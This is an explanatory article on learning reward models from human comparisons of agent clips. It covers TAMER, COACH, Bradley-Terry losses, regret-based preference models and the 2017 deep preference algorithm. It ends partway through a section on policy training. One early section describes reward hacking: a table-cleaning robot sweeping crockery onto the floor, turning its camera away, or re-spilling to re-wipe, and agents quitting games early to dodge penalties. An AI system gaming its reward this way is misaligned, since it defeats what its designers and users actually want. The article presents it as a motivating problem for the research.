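# Learning reward models from human preferences in reinforcement learning, and what it does for sample efficiency

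## Rewards, preferences and what sample efficiency means

Learning a reward model from human preferences is a way of training a computer program, the agent, when nobody can write down a formula for what it should do. A person watches pairs of short recordings of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one each time. A learning algorithm uses these choices to build a function, the reward model, that gives behaviour a numerical score, and the agent then trains to score highly. The method grew out of robotics and game-playing research in the 2010s and later spread to training language models. It is usually said to need little human feedback and to work on tasks whose goal is hard to put into a formula.

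### Reinforcement learning

The training half of the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which may be a video game, a physics simulation or a real room. At each time step it receives an observation (a camera image, say, or the angles of its joints), chooses an action, and gets back a reward, which is a single number. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make the total reward over time, the return, as large as possible. Most researchers count later rewards for somewhat less, so that the expected return of a policy π is

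$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that chance may do, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of its face value.

Learning by trial and error is slow. An agent may need millions of training samples to learn to play one video game well, according to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019). The reward is also the algorithm's only information about what the designer wanted.

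### A reward for cleaning a table

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table. The robot's reward must be a function of its sensors, and no sensor measures whether the table is clean. If the designer awards a point for every object that disappears from the camera's view of the table, the robot can earn the maximum reward by sweeping the crockery onto the floor or turning the camera to the wall. If the designer adds a bonus for each patch wiped, the robot can collect it repeatedly by spilling something on the same patch and wiping it again.

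A reward given only for success, such as one point for a clean table and nothing otherwise, is harder for an agent to exploit. But a robot that moves at random will almost never earn the point, so it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that the agent is then also rewarded for behaviour that merely tends to accompany success, and can collect these rewards without succeeding (reward hacking). Its examples include agents that gathered intermediate rewards but never reached the goal, and agents that quit a game early to escape negative rewards.

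Sometimes the problem is that the reward values are arbitrary. In 2009, Zhao and colleagues published a simulation of chemotherapy for reinforcement learning, in which the agent sets the monthly dose. They set the reward for the patient's death at −60. It is hard to justify −60 over −30 or −600, yet the choice affects which treatment the agent learns.

### Showing, scoring and judging

One alternative is to show the robot what to do. In behavioural cloning, a learning algorithm copies the action that a person took in each situation. In inverse reinforcement learning, it searches for a reward function under which the person's behaviour would have been the best available, then trains the agent on that function. Both methods need somebody to perform the task well, which takes a skilled person's time. This is feasible for the table, but may not be for a robot with many joints and a body nothing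 like a human one. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), considered the still harder case of swarms of small robots, where the designer can recognise good swarm behaviour but does not know what each robot should do to produce it.

Another problem with inverse reinforcement learning is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrated one, so the algorithm needs extra assumptions to rule it out. Kaufmann and colleagues add that agents trained this way struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

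Judging how well a task is done is easier than doing it, and a person could in principle watch the agent and supply the reward at every step. This is impractical when the agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, reduces the trainer's work by learning to predict the trainer's feedback. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the trainer watches the agent and marks its actions −1, 0 or +1. Supervised learning fits a function $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that predicts the mark for action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted mark. A later version, Deep TAMER, uses a deep neural network for $\hat{H}$. Its agent outperformed the people who had trained it, so the trainer's own skill at the task does not limit how well the agent can do.

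In their surveys, Zhang and colleagues treat $\hat{H}$ as a reward function, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues treat it as an estimate of the optimal action value, meaning the total reward expected after an action if the agent chooses the best actions from then on. The second reading fits the way the agent uses the function. The agent takes the highest-scoring action without calculating what comes later, so the trainer's +1 must already account for the consequences. At the table, the trainer has to approve of the arm moving left because the sponge is on the left.

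COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, is based on the observation that people's feedback depends on the agent's current behaviour. A trainer may praise the robot the first time it picks up a plate and stop praising once it does so every time. COACH therefore treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the current policy would usually achieve. In simulations with artificial trainers, MacGlashan and colleagues found that whether algorithms in this family converge depends critically on whether the feedback is of the kind the algorithm assumes. This is a problem because the kind of feedback varies with the task, the trainer and the instructions the trainer received.

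The other difficulty is the human time required. According to Christiano and colleagues, the agent in the COACH experiments learned only during episodes in which the trainer was giving feedback, and TAMER's test problems were simple enough for the agent to learn a policy quickly. Single actions are also hard to judge when a robot's body is complicated. Few people could say whether a particular torque at one knee was good, though they can easily see whether the robot fell over.

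A person might judge a longer stretch of behaviour and give it a score, perhaps from 1 to 10. A score can carry more information than a choice between two options, but only if the person uses the scale consistently. Someone who scores several hundred clips while the agent improves may well give a 4 in the third hour to behaviour they gave a 6 in the first. Comparisons don't require a consistent scale, though the evidence that they work better in practice is modest. Christiano and colleagues found them easier for people to provide in some domains, and equally useful for learning what people wanted. However, one choice between two clips yields only about one bit of information. It does not show how much better the preferred clip was, or whether either clip was good.

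### The preference cycle

In outline, the method repeats four steps.

1. The agent acts in the environment under its current policy, and the software keeps a record.
2. The software cuts short clips from the record and shows a person two of them. The person picks the better one, or declares them equal, or gives up on the pair.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model so that the clips people preferred get the higher totals.
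4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the rewards that the model predicts. The changed policy produces new behaviour, and from it come new clips.

Christiano and colleagues run these steps in parallel, so the agent does not wait for the person. The saving in human effort comes from step 4, because the reward model can score all of the agent's experience, most of which nobody watched. Kaufmann and colleagues compare this to semi-supervised learning, in which a few labelled examples make a large unlabelled collection usable.

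Collecting new comparisons as the agent trains also matters, because early clips of the table-cleaning robot show only flailing, and a reward model fitted to them cannot learn the difference between a wiped table and a smeared one. The agent may also find loopholes in the learned model, since it is still a reward function. Fresh comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour give the person a chance to mark down such exploits.

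### From maze robots to deep networks

Kaufmann and colleagues date the approach to 2011, when two groups independently introduced it as preference-based reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues ranked the actions available in a given state, but their algorithm derived the rankings from an existing reward function, without human input. Akrour and colleagues consulted an expert during learning.

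Their main test used a simulated robot in a maze, with eight infra-red sensors and two motors. The robot demonstrated a policy for up to 2,000 steps, the expert ranked the demonstration against earlier ones, and a ranking algorithm fitted a score to the order. The robot then searched for a policy that had a high score and also did something new, and demonstrated it. On average it reached the target after 39 demonstrations, while a robot that consulted the expert directly, with no learned score, needed 140. In both cases the expert was a rule in the program that favoured the run that came closer to the target or reached it sooner. A program that answers in place of a person is called a scripted teacher, and much of the later evidence also relies on scripted teachers.

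A year later, in *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) reduced each judgement to one bit, which recorded whether a run was better than the best so far. They also chose more carefully which runs to show. They tested the method on the chemotherapy simulation and on mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They compared it with inverse reinforcement learning that started from one expert demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning found an optimal policy after two rounds on chemotherapy and about seven on mountain car, and the preference method caught up after about 15 rankings on each. A program again stood in for the expert. In the chemotherapy task it favoured the treatment that ended with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity, and nobody had to assign a numerical penalty to a patient's death.

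The scoring functions in this work were linear, meaning that each was a weighted sum of features. In the 2011 and 2012 papers, a clustering algorithm grouped similar sensor and motor readings, and the features were the shares of time that the robot spent in each group. Christiano and colleagues later described the features as hand-coded, which does not fit these two papers.

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli learned policies for four small control tasks, using state features they supplied by hand. Their contribution was to have the expert compare pairs of short snippets instead of whole runs. Both snippets in a pair began in the same state, and they lasted ten or twenty steps in most tasks and a few seconds of riding in a bicycle task. The method therefore needed a simulator that could start from any chosen state.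 It inferred the expert's target policy directly, without a reward model, by assuming that the expert prefers whichever snippet looks more like what that policy would do.

The teachers in all these experiments were programs, though Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education*, later modelled a human expert's mistakes and lapses of interest. Christiano and colleagues moved to deep networks in 2017. They kept the short clips, dropped the common starting state, and replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network. They applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and people who knew nothing about the algorithm did much of the comparing.

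### What the word "sample" counts

In most of reinforcement learning, sample efficiency refers to how many environment steps an agent needs to learn a task. In the preference literature, it often refers to how many human judgements are needed. A method can reduce one number without reducing the other. This section uses separate names for three quantities.

Label efficiency, also called feedback efficiency, is how few human comparisons (also called labels or queries) a method needs to reach a given performance. Human time is how long people spend making those comparisons. Interaction efficiency is how few environment steps the agent needs to reach that performance.

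A count of labels can be misleading because one label may take several comparisons. The expert in the 2011 maze ranked each new demonstration among all the earlier ones, which usually takes more than one comparison. An expert who placed each of 39 demonstrations by repeatedly halving the list would need up to 171 comparisons, while the 2012 method would have used 38. Human time is also not proportional to the number of labels. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but used less than ten times as much human time, because their clips lasted a second or two and people answered in three to five seconds.

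Every claim of efficiency also depends on a baseline, and four are common. The 2017 paper's best-known figure is that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment. This compares the method with a person judging every interaction. The figure fairly describes how the method makes human feedback practical, but the baseline is hypothetical because nobody had attempted to judge everything at that scale.

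Training on the true reward, which comes with a benchmark task and which experimenters withhold from the preference-trained agent, is a much harder baseline to beat. It uses no human labels, so a preference method cannot need fewer. Measuring against it can show how much performance is lost, or how many extra steps the agent takes, when human comparisons replace the reward. Christiano and colleagues aimed to do nearly as well, though they note that human judgements can sometimes guide an agent better than the true reward does.

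*APRIL* compared rankings with demonstrations, which are different units. Using fifteen rankings instead of one expert demonstration is worthwhile if nobody can give the demonstration, but not if someone can. Finally, a paper may compare one preference method with another. On mountain car, Wilson and colleagues needed more than 500 random queries to match 50 chosen by their algorithm. That is a tenfold gain in label efficiency over random selection, but it doesn't show whether either method beats a demonstration.

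An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. Three methods train the table-cleaning robot to the same standard. The robot takes ten steps a second. A person watches two recordings side by side, and needs 4 seconds to compare two-second clips and 75 seconds to compare whole one-minute attempts.

| Method | Comparisons | Human time | Environment steps | Share of steps a person saw |
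|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short clips | 1,000 | 67 minutes | 10 million | 0.4% |
| B: whole attempts | 200 | 250 minutes | 10 million | 2.4% |
| C: short clips, with better reuse of past experience | 1,000 | 67 minutes | 2 million | 2% |

Method B needs a fifth as many comparisons as method A, but almost four times as much of the person's time. Method C saves the robot 8 million steps, or about nine days of continuous wiping, but doesn't reduce the person's work. The share of steps that a person saw falls, and so looks better, whenever the agent wastes more steps. By that measure, C looks five times worse than A only because it takes fewer steps in total.

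The 2011 maze robot is probably a real example of this. It tried seven candidate policies in each of ten rounds between demonstrations, so 39 demonstrations imply roughly 2,700 runs through the maze. The robot without a learned score made about 140 runs, if it ran only the policies that the expert judged. Akrour and colleagues counted calls to the expert, and by that count their method was more than three times as efficient. But they wanted to train robots without a simulator, and a physical robot would have to drive through the maze for each of those 2,700 runs.

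## Fitting a reward model to human comparisons

The reward model learns from people's choices between clips to assign a number to every step the agent takes. The method combines an old statistical model of choice with ordinary neural network training. It also makes an assumption about how people judge clips, and later researchers have tested that assumption and proposed alternatives.

### The record of a comparison

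Each comparison is recorded as clip A, clip B and a number μ for the judgement. A clip is a list of observations and actions, $(o_0,a_0),\dots,(o_{k-1},a_{k-1})$. The number μ is 1 if the person preferred clip A, 0 if they preferred clip B, and 0.5 if they called the clips equal. If the person could not compare the clips, the software discards the pair.

Christiano and colleagues gave contractors an arrow key for each of the four answers. "Tie" meant that the clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" meant that the contractor didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. For a task where the agent balances a pendulum, the researchers warned contractors to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it was off the side of the screen. Ties show that two clips deserve similar scores, and Christiano and colleagues note that ties carry significant information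 as long as they are not too common.

### From rewards to probabilities

The reward model, written $\hat r$, takes an observation and an action and returns a number. A clip's score is the total over its steps:

$$\hat R(A)=\sum_t \hat r(o_t^A,a_t^A)$$

A perfectly consistent person would always pick the clip with the higher total. Real people are less reliable, especially when two clips are close, so the method predicts a probability:

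$$\hat P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)}+e^{\hat R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(A)-\hat R(B))}}$$

The symbol $A \succ B$ means that the person prefers A to B. The probability of this preference follows the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It depends only on the gap, which is A's total reward minus B's. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88%, and 5 gives more than 99%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other.

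Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives a high probability to the answers people actually gave. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all recorded comparisons:

$$L=-\sum \left[\,\mu \ln \hat P(A\succ B)+(1-\mu)\ln \hat P(B\succ A)\,\right]$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, minimising the loss is logistic regression on the difference between the two options' features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Christiano and colleagues used a neural network with two layers of 64 units for simulated robots, and an image-processing network that took the last four frames as input for Atari.

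### A worked example

Suppose the current reward model gives these predictions for two three-step clips.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Clip B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The gap is 0.5, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or about 0.62. If the person chooses A, the loss is $-\ln 0.62$, or about 0.47. If they choose B, it is about 0.97. A model that always predicted 50% would have a loss of 0.69 either way.

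The derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted reward is $\hat P(A\succ B)-\mu$ at each step of clip A and the negative of that at each step of clip B. If the person chose A, the derivative is −0.38 for A's steps and +0.38 for B's. To lower the loss, training raises A's predicted rewards and lowers B's.

With a step size of 0.1, and if each prediction could move independently, A's three rewards would each rise by 0.038 and B's would each fall by 0.038. The gap would grow from 0.5 to 0.73 and the probability from 0.62 to 0.67. The size of the update depends on how wrong the model was. If it had given A a probability of 0.99, the derivative would be only −0.01. After a tie, μ is 0.5 and the update brings the two totals closer together.

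### How a judgement on a clip reaches its steps

The person judged the whole clip and didn't say which step decided the choice, so the update raises the rewards of all three steps in A equally, though perhaps only the second mattered. The reward model can still learn to give the steps different rewards because similar steps appear in many clips.

Suppose the table-cleaning robot reaches for its sponge in the third step of both clips. The reward model must predict the same reward for the same step, so the increase from clip A and the decrease from clip B cancel. Over several hundred comparisons, reaching for the sponge will appear about as often in losing clips as in winning ones, so its predicted reward will end up in the middle. Wiping will appear mostly in winning clips, so its predicted reward will rise.

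A reward model can learn which behaviours people prefer only if those behaviours vary separately. If a robot always lifts its elbow when it wipes, the comparisons cannot show whether people liked the wiping or the elbow lift, and the reward model may reward both.

### What comparisons leave open

Adding 5 to every reward in the worked example raises both totals by 15 but leaves the gap at 0.5, so the probability and the loss don't change. As Liu and colleagues explain, comparisons can only identify differences in reward, so practitioners either fix the level by convention or use the model only to rank options. Christiano and colleagues shift the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero.

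They also fix the scale, with a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Comparisons contain some information about scale, because doubling every reward in the example would raise the probability from 0.62 to 0.73, which would fit a person who chooses more consistently. But doubling the rewards doesn't change which policy is best, and a reinforcement learning algorithm tuned for rewards of one size may work badly with another.

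Adding a constant to every reward, unlike rescaling the rewards, can change which policy is best. It is harmless if all episodes (attempts at the task from start to finish) have the same length. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a simple maze in which the agent gets −1 for each step until it reaches the goal, so the best policy is to reach the goal quickly. If 2 is added to every reward, the agent gets +1 for each step, and the best policy is never to reach the goal. When the clips being compared have the same length, both reward functions fit the comparisons equally well. Knox and colleagues found that the standard method performed catastrophically in such maze-like tasks until they added a workaround.

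The 2017 experiments avoided this problem by removing variable-length episodes. For example, a robot that fell over received a penalty, and the episode continued. But Christiano and colleagues said they made the change because ending an episode when the robot falls gives away information about the task.

### Wrong answers and overfitting

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person almost never makes a mistake when the gap is large. In reality people press the wrong key on easy pairs too. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, half of them going to each clip. The probability becomes

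$$0.9\,\hat P(A\succ B)+0.05$$

which is about 0.61 in the worked example instead of 0.62.

The correction makes little difference there, but it matters for obvious pairs. Suppose the gap is 10 in favour of A and the person presses the key for B by accident. Without the correction, the loss is 10 and its derivative is near its maximum size, so training pushes the reward model strongly towards fitting the mistake. With the correction, the loss cannot exceed 3.0 and the derivative is below 0.001. A drawback is that a correct answer also barely changes the reward model when it is confidently wrong about a pair.

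Overfitting is a risk because a network with thousands of weights is trained on a few hundred comparisons and could memorise the answers. Christiano and colleagues hold out 1/e (about 37%) of the comparisons. They also penalise large weights, and adjust the penalty during training to keep the loss on the held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training ones. A higher ratio suggests that the model is memorising, and a lower one suggests that the penalty is too strong.

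In most experiments, the method also trains three reward models instead of one. Each is trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear several times and others not at all. The method normalises the three outputs and averages them. Where the models disagree, the comparisons have not yet determined the reward, and the method uses this disagreement to choose which clips to show next.

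### Clips against single frames

Christiano and colleagues tested several of these choices with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method to measure its effect. In the robot tasks, they shortened the clips from the usual 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps, to a single step. The agents performed very differently, and the researchers concluded that single frames would need significantly more comparisons to give the same results. A script answered the comparisons using the exact true reward, so the difference did not arise because people find still images confusing. Comparing two single frames covers only two steps, down from as many as 120 with clips.

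Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. A long clip still yields only one answer, which training has to spread over more steps.

The best clip length also depends on how long people take to compare clips. The contractors needed some time to understand the situation even in very short clips, and for longer clips their response time grew in proportion to the length. Christiano and colleagues tried to pick the shortest length at which this proportional growth had begun, because shorter clips would have wasted the effort people spent working out what was happening. In Atari, they also found longer clips easier to compare because of the added context.

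*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) finds a similar trade-off in clip length for a method that trains the policy on clip comparisons without a reward model. Its theoretical error bound favours an intermediate length, and in a small experiment, clips that were too short or too long could give worse results.

### Comparisons against numerical scores

In another ablation, the scripted teacher reported the exact total reward of each clip instead of comparing clips, and the reward model learned to predict that number. These scores carry more information than comparisons.

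In the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than numerical scores. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the size of the rewards varies a lot, which makes the exact number hard to predict, while a comparison only requires the model to get the order right. In the Atari games, they limited each reward to between −1 and 1, so the model mainly had to predict its sign. The two kinds of feedback gave significantly different results on individual games, but neither was consistently better.

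A program gave all the scores in these experiments, so they test the learning algorithm and do not measure how consistently people would score clips. Christiano and colleagues report only their own impression of that consistency.

### Human time for comparisons and simple labels

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) timed two kinds of labelling in a car-racing game. The labeller either compared two 20-step clips or marked single steps as good (the car reached a new piece of track), unsafe (it was on grass or the kerb) or neutral. The researchers call the single-step marks sparse labels.

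A comparison took 7.09 seconds on average, about four times as long as a sparse label, which took 1.66 seconds. Comparisons took 7.36 seconds if the labeller could also call the clips equal. The best model trained on sparse labels used 2,205 of them and the best models trained on comparisons used 500, about an hour of labelling in each case. When labelling time was equal and longer than 20 minutes, the models trained on comparisons drove considerably better.

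This evidence is useful because it measures human time directly, but it comes from one game and mostly from one labeller. A second person who labelled some of the same pairs took a similar time, 6.39 seconds without ties and 7.48 with them. The clips came from a learned simulator that showed the boundaries between pieces of track poorly, so the labeller often had to guess whether the car had reached a new piece, the event worth most in the game's scoring. Sparse labels might do better in a game with clear pictures.

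Kazantzidis and colleagues also tried to get more information from each comparison by asking whether each clip was safe. If exactly one clip was safe, μ was set to 1 in favour of that clip. If both were safe, an ordinary preference for A gave a μ of only 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss for a μ of 0.75 is lowest when the clips' totals differ by about 1.1, while the loss for a μ of 1 keeps falling as the gap grows, so safety has more influence on training. The extra questions raised the time per comparison to 7.88 seconds. The car then spent significantly less time on the grass, but it also covered less track than the car trained on plain comparisons with ties.

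### Rankings of several clips

A person can also rank several clips, which Kaufmann and colleagues list as a separate type of feedback. A ranking of four clips implies six pairwise comparisons. It picks out one of 24 possible orders, so it carries up to 4.6 bits of information, compared with at most one bit for a single pairwise comparison.

The simplest way to use a ranking is to split it into pairs and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to each. This treats the pairs as independent, although someone who puts A above B and B above C has already decided between A and C. The usual alternative is the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best of all K clips, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

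$$\hat P(1\succ 2\succ\dots\succ K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{\hat R(k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{\hat R(j)}}$$

With two clips, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If we add a third clip C with a total of 0 to the worked example, the order A, B, C has probability 0.51 × 0.62, or about 0.32.

The formula assumes that the odds of preferring one clip to another do not depend on which other clips are shown. If the third clip is instead a near copy of A, the predicted probability that B comes first drops from 0.38 to 0.23. Yet a person who prefers B to A would presumably prefer it to the copy as well, so the true probability should hardly change. Ranking four clips also takes longer than making a single comparison, so it saves human time only if it is faster than making the several comparisons that would give the same information.

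### Do people judge by summed reward?

All the methods so far assume that people prefer the clip in which the agent collected more reward. Knox and colleagues argue that this ignores where the agent started and where it ended up. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, and another shows a car escaping the same danger with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because the scrape lowers the reward in the second and the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would probably choose the second.

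They propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available ones. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward an agent can expect from state $s$ if it acts as well as possible. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the optimal action value, which is that total if the agent takes action $a$ first. Then

$$\text{regret}(A)=\sum_t\left[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

and the probability of preferring A is the same logistic function as before, applied to regret(B) − regret(A). The best action in any state has a regret of zero, and every other action has a positive regret.

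The two models differ in the maze with a reward of −1 per step when the agent takes two steps towards the goal in one clip and two steps away in the other. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the standard model predicts a 50% chance that the person will choose either one. From a distance of $d$ steps, the best possible total is $-d$. A step away earns −1 and leaves the agent $d+1$ steps from the goal, so the best total becomes $-d-2$ and the step has a regret of 2. The clip with two steps away therefore has a regret of 4, and the other has none. The regret model predicts a 98% chance that the person will choose the clip that heads towards the goal.

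Knox and colleagues also prove that comparisons based on regret can contain information that comparisons based on summed reward lack. Suppose one action always gives 0, and another is a gamble that either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal chance. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. A person who judges outcomes by reward and never makes a mistake will rank the prize above 0 and 0 above the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so no number of these answers can reveal the best action. A person who judges by regret will prefer the gamble if the prize is 11, even when it loses, and the safe action if the prize is 9. Random mistakes of the kind Bradley and Terry assumed would help in the summed-reward case, because the frequency of each answer would then reveal the size of the difference in reward.

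To study how people judge clips of behavior, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a grid. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching its destination and −50 for running into a sheep, with small rewards and penalties along the way. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, compared clips from the game. The regret model predicted their choices better than the summed-reward model did, and reward functions fitted with it tended to lead to better policies.

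This is good evidence that summed reward does not describe people's preferences in such a game, but weaker evidence that regret does so in general. The game is small and has no randomness, so a trained worker can see the best move. Assmus and colleagues object that people may not know the best policy, and then they cannot estimate regret. Their model adds to the clip's reward an estimate of the reward the agent would collect afterwards if it kept following the policy shown in the clip. A person then only has to guess how the agent will continue, and would still favour the clip that heads towards the goal.

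The instructions given to human judges may matter as much as the formula. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only events they saw in the clip and, in Atari, not to worry about how the agent got into its situation. Contractors who follow these instructions will answer more as the summed-reward model predicts. Knox and colleagues also suspect that training and interface design can change how people judge.

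Regret also takes more computation to use than summed reward, because $V^*$ and $Q^*$ depend on the reward function. Whenever the reward model changes, calculating them means solving the reinforcement learning problem again or approximating the answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that regret fits the human data better, but says summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler and much research builds on it.

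The wrong assumption may also do less harm than it seems. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers the case where people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. The two formulas then give a best fit of $\hat r(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, up to a constant. This is zero for the best action and negative for all others, so an agent that maximises the sum of $\hat r$ still behaves optimally, provided the constant does not change which behaviour is best, as is the case when episodes have a fixed length.

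### Memory and decisive moments

The standard method also assumes that a step's reward depends only on what is happening at that step, and that every step counts equally. Both assumptions can fail. Whether a robot has completed a double backflip depends on how many times it has already turned, and one fall may decide a person's opinion of a whole clip.

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) replaces the plain sum with a weighted one, $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$. The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, learns both from the comparisons using the same cross-entropy loss. The weights help explain the person's choices, but the agent trains only on the rewards $\hat r_t$.

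The experiments used fixed collections of recorded behaviour, so the agents learned without acting in the environment. The researchers themselves made 100 to 1,000 comparisons for each collection. This took ten minutes or less for most collections and one to two hours for the others. The table gives average scores normalised against an expert's score for the maze, walking and hopping tasks, and the percentage of successful attempts for the robot arm.

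| Tasks | True reward | Standard reward model | Reward with memory, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The gain is large in the mazes, where the robot's direction matters and a single moment may not show it. The gain is less consistent in the other tasks. Most of the difference in walking and hopping comes from one of the four collections, where the standard model scored 11.6 and the Preference Transformer 84.5. For the robot arm, the difference is about two points. The middle columns suggest that memory alone adds little in the mazes, but the model with memory also used an older type of network, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the weights from that of the transformer. Kim and colleagues also used 300 comparisons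 to train a one-legged robot to do double backflips, which the standard model failed to learn.

When researchers test these methods with a scripted teacher, it usually picks the clip with the higher summed true reward, so its answers satisfy the standard assumption by construction. Such an experiment cannot show whether the assumption holds for people. Kim and colleagues had people and a scripted teacher judge the same pairs and found high rates of disagreement in all their tasks. In one maze example, the person chose the clip in which the robot was heading the right way, and the scripted teacher did not. On some of the easier tasks, the standard reward model did better with the scripted teacher than with people.

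## Training an agent on the learned reward: the 2017 algorithm and its results

Training an agent on a learned reward is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning because the reward is only partly right and changes whenever new comparisons arrive. The algorithm that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017 deals with both problems, and most later methods started from it.

### Three processes at once

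The software runs the preference cycle as three parallel processes, which train the policy, collect comparisons and refit the reward model.

Kaufmann and colleagues consider this arrangement essential for practical use, because a person doesn't have to be present all the time. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), people labeled clips in batches about every six hours, and the agent took about 1.2 million steps between batches.

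At first the agent has no useful reward model to maximise, so people begin by comparing clips of an untrained agent, which moves at random. These comparisons make up a quarter of the total for the simulated robots, and there are 500 of them for each Atari game. In Atari, the software also trains the reward model on them for 200 passes before policy training begins, because the agent might otherwise learn a bad policy from a meaningless reward and never recover.

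The remaining comparisons arrive at a declining rate. In Atari, the rate after $T$ steps is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T+5{,}000{,}000}$$

The labeling rate halves after 5 million steps and falls to one eleventh of its starting value by the end of a 50-million-step run. If 5,000 comparisons remain after the first 500, people make about one comparison every 2,400 steps at the beginning and one every 26,000 at the end. Almost half of the 5,000 fall in the first 10 million steps. The robots follow the same formula with 2 million in place of 5 million. Christiano and colleagues wanted a good reward model early on but also needed some labels later, when the agent would be behaving in new ways. With real contractors the schedule was only approximate because they worked at uneven rates.

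The Atari version trains the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, which gives more weight to the agent's recent play. Choosing which pairs to label by how much the reward models disagreed made the results worse in some tasks.

### Learning from a reward that changes

Any reinforcement learning algorithm could in principle use the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods, which make an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse.

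For Atari they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a synchronous version of an algorithm called A3C. It plays 16 copies of the game at once and updates the policy every five steps. For the first of the five steps, it estimates how much better than expected the action was by

$$\hat A_t=\hat r_t+\gamma \hat r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^4\hat r_{t+4}+\gamma^5V(o_{t+5})-V(o_t)$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the learned reward at step $t$, γ is 0.99, and $V(o)$ is a neural network's estimate of the total reward to come after observation $o$. The 2017 algorithm trained the robots with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update.

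Both algorithms are on-policy, meaning that they learn only from the current policy's behaviour and then discard that experience. This is wasteful, but it keeps the rewards up to date. Suppose the reward model at first gives the table-cleaning robot +0.8 for pushing a plate towards the edge, because any contact with the crockery looked like progress in the earliest clips. After another fifty comparisons, it gives −0.5 for the same push. An on-policy algorithm uses the −0.5 the next time the robot pushes a plate. An off-policy algorithm also learns from stored steps, thousands of which may still carry the old +0.8, so it continues to reinforce pushing plates. In A2C the estimate $V$ is also out of date for a while, but every new batch of experience corrects it.

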